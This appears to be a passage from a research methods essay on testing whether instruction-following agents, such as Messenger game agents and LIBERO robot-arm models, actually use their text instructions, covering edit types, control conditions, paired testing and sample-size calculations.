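Agents often fail to use some of their inputs. *Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that follow written directions through photographs of real buildings. With one training method, an agent that received the images succeeded 40.4% of the time in familiar buildings and 29.0% in new ones. A copy trained without images succeeded 34.1% and 35.2% of the time, so the images lowered the success rate in new buildings. Both agents read the directions, so this experiment shows only that an agent can fail to make good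 use of an input that seems essential.

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) found that a text-adventure agent could reach high scores even with all meaning removed from the words.

The clearest evidence about instructions comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls the arm using camera images and a typed instruction. It succeeded 97.1% of the time with the original instructions and 81.5% with rewritten ones. The second score isn't strong evidence that the model understood the instructions, because its success on one group of tasks hardly changed when the researchers left the instruction blank. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models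 tended to carry out the original task.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*LIBERO-PRO*, 2025) replaced an instruction with "xxx" and saw almost the same movements. They call this stability "illusory robustness", and their benchmark separates rewordings from edits that change the task.

How much a model needs its instruction depends on the tasks. Fang, Feng and colleagues measured OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with and without instructions on the four groups of LIBERO tasks (*When Vision Overrides Language*, 2026). The group descriptions come from *When Does Language Matter?* (2026).

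| Group | What varies between tasks | With instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Layout of the objects | 97.6% | 83.2% |
| Object | Which objects are present | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Goal | Only the goal | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| Long | Objects, layout and goal | 94.5% | 85.0% |

The scene is the same for every task in the Goal group, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. In the other groups, it can usually infer the task from the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a similar pattern for a different model, which had a success rate of 96.2% on the Object tasks and 5.4% on the Goal tasks when it received only a generic command such as "do something". Fei and colleagues report a clear drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

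Fang and colleagues also wrote new instructions for the existing scenes, each describing a task the robot could physically do. Given these, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4% of the time and the old one 78.6% of the time. Much of this behaviour would have looked like robustness in a test that only reworded the original instructions.

Newer models score well on the rewritten instructions in LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% for its model. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for another, but warns that its results don't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations. Without scores for blank and changed instructions, it is hard to know how much these results depend on reading the instructions.

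### A drop is not proof of reading either

An agent's performance can drop when its text is garbled even if the agent was not reading the text, as OpenVLA-OFT shows. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with four kinds of edit to the instruction. It kept 64–67% of its original success rate under three of them, which included paraphrases and typing errors. It kept only 0.4% under the fourth, which added competing text to the instruction, and even the mildest version of this edit caused the collapse.

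A model that makes little use of an instruction's meaning can evidently still perform worse when the instruction's form changes. So the only convincing evidence that an agent reads the text is that its behaviour changes in the way the new text requires.

A test that swaps roles should use games that the agent has not trained on. In Hanjie and colleagues' results, txt2π won 94% of the S2 training games but only 0.3% of the test games. The 44 training games use each trio of entities about twice on average, with different roles, so an agent that moved perfectly but never read could win only about half of them. txt2π therefore probably used the manual to recognise which training game it was in, without learning to follow the manual for a new game.

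### Controls for Messenger

The best no-text control is a separate copy of the agent that trains and plays without a manual, as Hu and colleagues did with images. Removing the text only at test time gives the agent an input it never saw in training. EMMA can't run with an empty manual, because its attention weights would have nothing to sum over.

G-ID is a poor substitute for this control. Hanjie and colleagues give it a list of the symbols for the enemy, the message and the goal, not just a game number as its name suggests. It has all the information it needs but fails on new games because it memorised the roles in training. Its 5.2% win rate is therefore only a rough guide to how an agent without any information about the roles would do.

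*Shifting the Baseline* (2018) shows why it is worth measuring how well a model scores when part of its input is withheld. On one set of questions about simulated houses, a full model answered 64.0% correctly and a model given only the question text answered 48.8%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 19.8%. On another set, built with some randomisation, the text-only model did no better than the simple baseline (41.7%), while the full model scored 88.3%.

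Shuffling words and swapping roles test different things. Shuffling the words within a description removes the grammar but keeps "thief" and "message" together, so an agent that only spots keywords may still do well. Swapping the roles between descriptions makes the manual false while leaving its grammar intact. If the game stays the same, an agent that follows the manual will go to the wrong entity and lose nearly every time. An agent that ignores the manual will play as before, so a low win rate on this test is a sign that the agent reads the manual well.

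Swapping the roles in both the manual and the game gives a fair game with a different solution. But the swap may create a pairing the agent saw in training, such as a thief with the message, which makes the game easier. The test should therefore report results for new and familiar pairings separately.

To separate linking errors from other problems, O-Map should play with every edited manual for which it has correct links.

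People should play the edited games too. The 98% win rate for human experts on S2 applies only to unedited manuals, so nobody knows how often people win when a description is missing. The researcher should tell only some of the players about the one-of-each rule.

Gardner and colleagues' results show how a human baseline can change the way a drop in a model's score is interpreted. On questions about what a pronoun or description in a passage refers to, a model's score fell by 15.1 points after the edits, and people's scores fell by 6.8. The edited questions were therefore probably somewhat harder, and not all of the model's drop reflects a weakness specific to the model. On film reviews, people's scores hardly changed (94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after).

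### Making clean edits

Each edit should change one thing. A short program can check whether the edited manual still contains the right amount of information by listing the six possible role assignments and crossing out those the manual rules out. One assignment should remain after a single deletion, two after two deletions and all six if the manual is empty. Xu and colleagues had a language model do a similar check on their office and tool tasks, rejecting edits that changed more than one input or left no way to succeed.

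The published Synonyms test introduces new names and also changes the style of the text. To separate these two effects, the researcher should compare familiar and new names in the same templates.

People should check the synonyms before any agent is tested on them. A simple method is to show ten people the new word and the list of twelve entities, ask which entity it means, and keep the word only if at least nine choose correctly. "Hound" should pass, but "drone" might not because it could mean the robot or the airplane. This check would also have caught the swapped names in Hill and colleagues' word list, such as "pen" for "pencil".

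The new words also have to be absent from training. They should be checked against every word in the collection, not just the three official names for each entity, because the workers who rewrote the descriptions added names of their own. The collection has only 1,125 different words, so a person could read through the list in an hour. The check should include plurals, misspellings and compounds, since "steamship" contains a name used in training.

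Added descriptions should vary in how closely they resemble the real ones. The added line could describe:

- an absent entity with an unrelated name, such as an orb in a game with a ship
- an absent entity with a confusable name, such as a "winged creature" in a game with a "flying machine"
- an entity that is on the grid, but with the wrong movement and role, like the decoy in S3.

With the decoy, the player has to infer the correct behaviour from how the entity moves, rather than behave as it would without the added line. Each kind of line should assign the roles of enemy, message and goal equally often. Adding a second, true description of something in the game is a useful control because it makes the manual longer without making it misleading. The position of the added line does not affect EMMA or BAM, but tests of agents built on language models should vary it.

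How the researcher chooses the edits also affects what the result means. Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar (2023), in *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning*, added details from a picture to its caption, turning "girl on a chair" into "little girl on a wooden chair". People rated these captions as highly as the originals. But the method favours words that reduce the match between caption and picture as measured by CLIP, a model that compares text with images, and CLIP was also one of the models under test. CLIP's ranking score fell by about 15%, which is therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical added detail. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing edits without consulting a model, which is better for estimating an average loss.

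Deletions should be balanced by role, which is easy to do by having the agent play every game three times, once without each of the three descriptions. To remove an entity's role but keep its movement, the researcher can replace "The thief running away from you has the secret message" with "The thief is running away from you".

### Playing the same games twice

Each trained copy should play the same games from the same starting positions with and without the edit. Chen and colleagues do this for robots, matching every edited run to an unedited run of the same task with the same random seed. They report both the percentage-point drop in success and the share of success retained, and tests on Messenger should report both too.

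In S2, the agent and the three entities start in four possible places, which gives $4\times3\times2\times1=24$ arrangements. Playing all 32 test games from every arrangement takes 768 episodes for each trained copy and each version of the manual. The entities should also move the same way in both episodes of each pair.

If an agent plays the same games with the original and the edited text, testers can count the games it wins only before the edit and those it wins only after. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares robot models in this way. In one test with altered camera positions, a new model completed 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline completed. In another test, the counts were 31 and 28, so the totals of completed tasks differed by only three, although the models had different results on 59 tasks.

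Recording how each loss happens is also useful, whether the agent touches an enemy, reaches the goal too early or runs out of time, with or without the message. The researcher can also record EMMA's attention weights. Hanjie and colleagues gave EMMA twelve descriptions, one for each entity, and found that it placed most of each symbol's weight on the right description. Repeating this with new names would show directly whether EMMA links "pickpocket" to the thief.

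### How many games are enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a fall in the win rate from $p=0.85$ to $p'=0.78$, as in the Append test. If all episodes are independent, a standard formula gives the number needed with each version of the manual:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p(1-p)+p'(1-p')\,]}{(p-p')^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.2991}{0.0049}\approx480$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Detecting the fall to 33% under Delete would take only about ten episodes, although the formula is unreliable for such small samples. Comparing two agents' losses takes far more episodes. Showing that EMMA's 7-point loss under Append is really larger than BAM's 5-point loss would take about 15,000 for each agent on each version of the manual.

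Pairing can reduce these numbers. If $\psi$ is the share of pairs in which the two results differ, the number of pairs needed is

$$n=\frac{7.84\,[\,\psi-(p-p')^2\,]}{(p-p')^2}$$

If the agent loses 11% of games only with the edited text and wins 4% only with the edited text, then $\psi$, the share of pairs whose two results differ, is 0.15, and about 230 pairs are enough. If the two results in a pair are unrelated, $\psi$ is about 0.30 and the test needs about 480 pairs.

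But episodes of the same game are not independent. An agent that confuses the bird with the airplane may lose a game with both of them from nearly every starting position. With $G$ games, $m$ episodes of each and a correlation of $\rho$ between episodes of the same game, the effective number of episodes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Gm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Playing 32 games 15 times each gives 480 episodes. If the correlation $\rho$ between episodes of the same game is 0.1, they give only as much information as 200 independent episodes, and playing the same 32 games more times could never raise that above $32/0.1=320$. Pairing each game's results under the two manuals corrects for games that are hard under both, but not for an edit that hurts some games more than others, as an easily confused name would.

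Adding games would therefore help more than running extra episodes of the same ones. Messenger's twelve entities allow 1,320 combinations of entities and roles, and the researchers used 108 of them for training, validation and testing. Some of the others could become test games, as long as they satisfy the rule about pairings not seen in training.

The number of seeds also limits how small a loss the test can detect. If the loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, three runs give a 95% confidence interval of at least 7.5 points on either side of the average loss, however many games each copy plays. A 7-point loss could then still be due to chance. With five runs the margin is 3.7 points, and with ten it is 2.1. Hanjie and colleagues trained each agent for up to 12 hours on S1 and 48 hours on S2, so ten runs of one agent on both would take up to 25 days on a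 single graphics card like theirs.

### A protocol for Messenger

A reasonable plan is to train ten copies of each agent, have every copy play at least the 32 S2 test games from all 24 starting arrangements, and use the same games for every version of the manual. The researcher should decide in advance which comparisons matter most, because with this many conditions a few apparent drops in performance will occur by chance.

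The role swaps should come first, because if an agent doesn't change its route when the roles change, stable results on the other edits are weak evidence of how well it reads. Every row should include win rates for each game and seed, the loss in points, and retention where the correct behaviour stays the same.

| Edit | Correct behaviour | Controls | Additional measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Follow the manual and win | Copy trained without text, O-Map, people | How losses happen |
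| Roles swapped in manual and game | Take the new route | Copy trained without text | Share of pairs with both versions won |
| Roles swapped in manual only | Follow the manual, and so lose | Copy trained without text | First entity touched |
| Words shuffled within descriptions | Same route, if the words still make it clear | People reading the same text | Loss compared with people's |
| Line added about an absent entity | Same route | Extra true description | Loss by similarity of name and by stated role |
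| Decoy added about an entity on the grid | Same route, after watching it move | People, extra true description | First entity touched |
| One description deleted | Same route, by elimination | Role removed but movement kept, O-Map, people | Loss by deleted role, and how losses happen |
| Two descriptions deleted | Best guess, with at most 50% wins | People | Win rate compared with 50% |
| Templates with familiar names | Same route | Original free-form descriptions | Effect of style alone |
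| Same templates with new names | Same route | Templates with familiar names, O-Map, people | Attention on the correct description |
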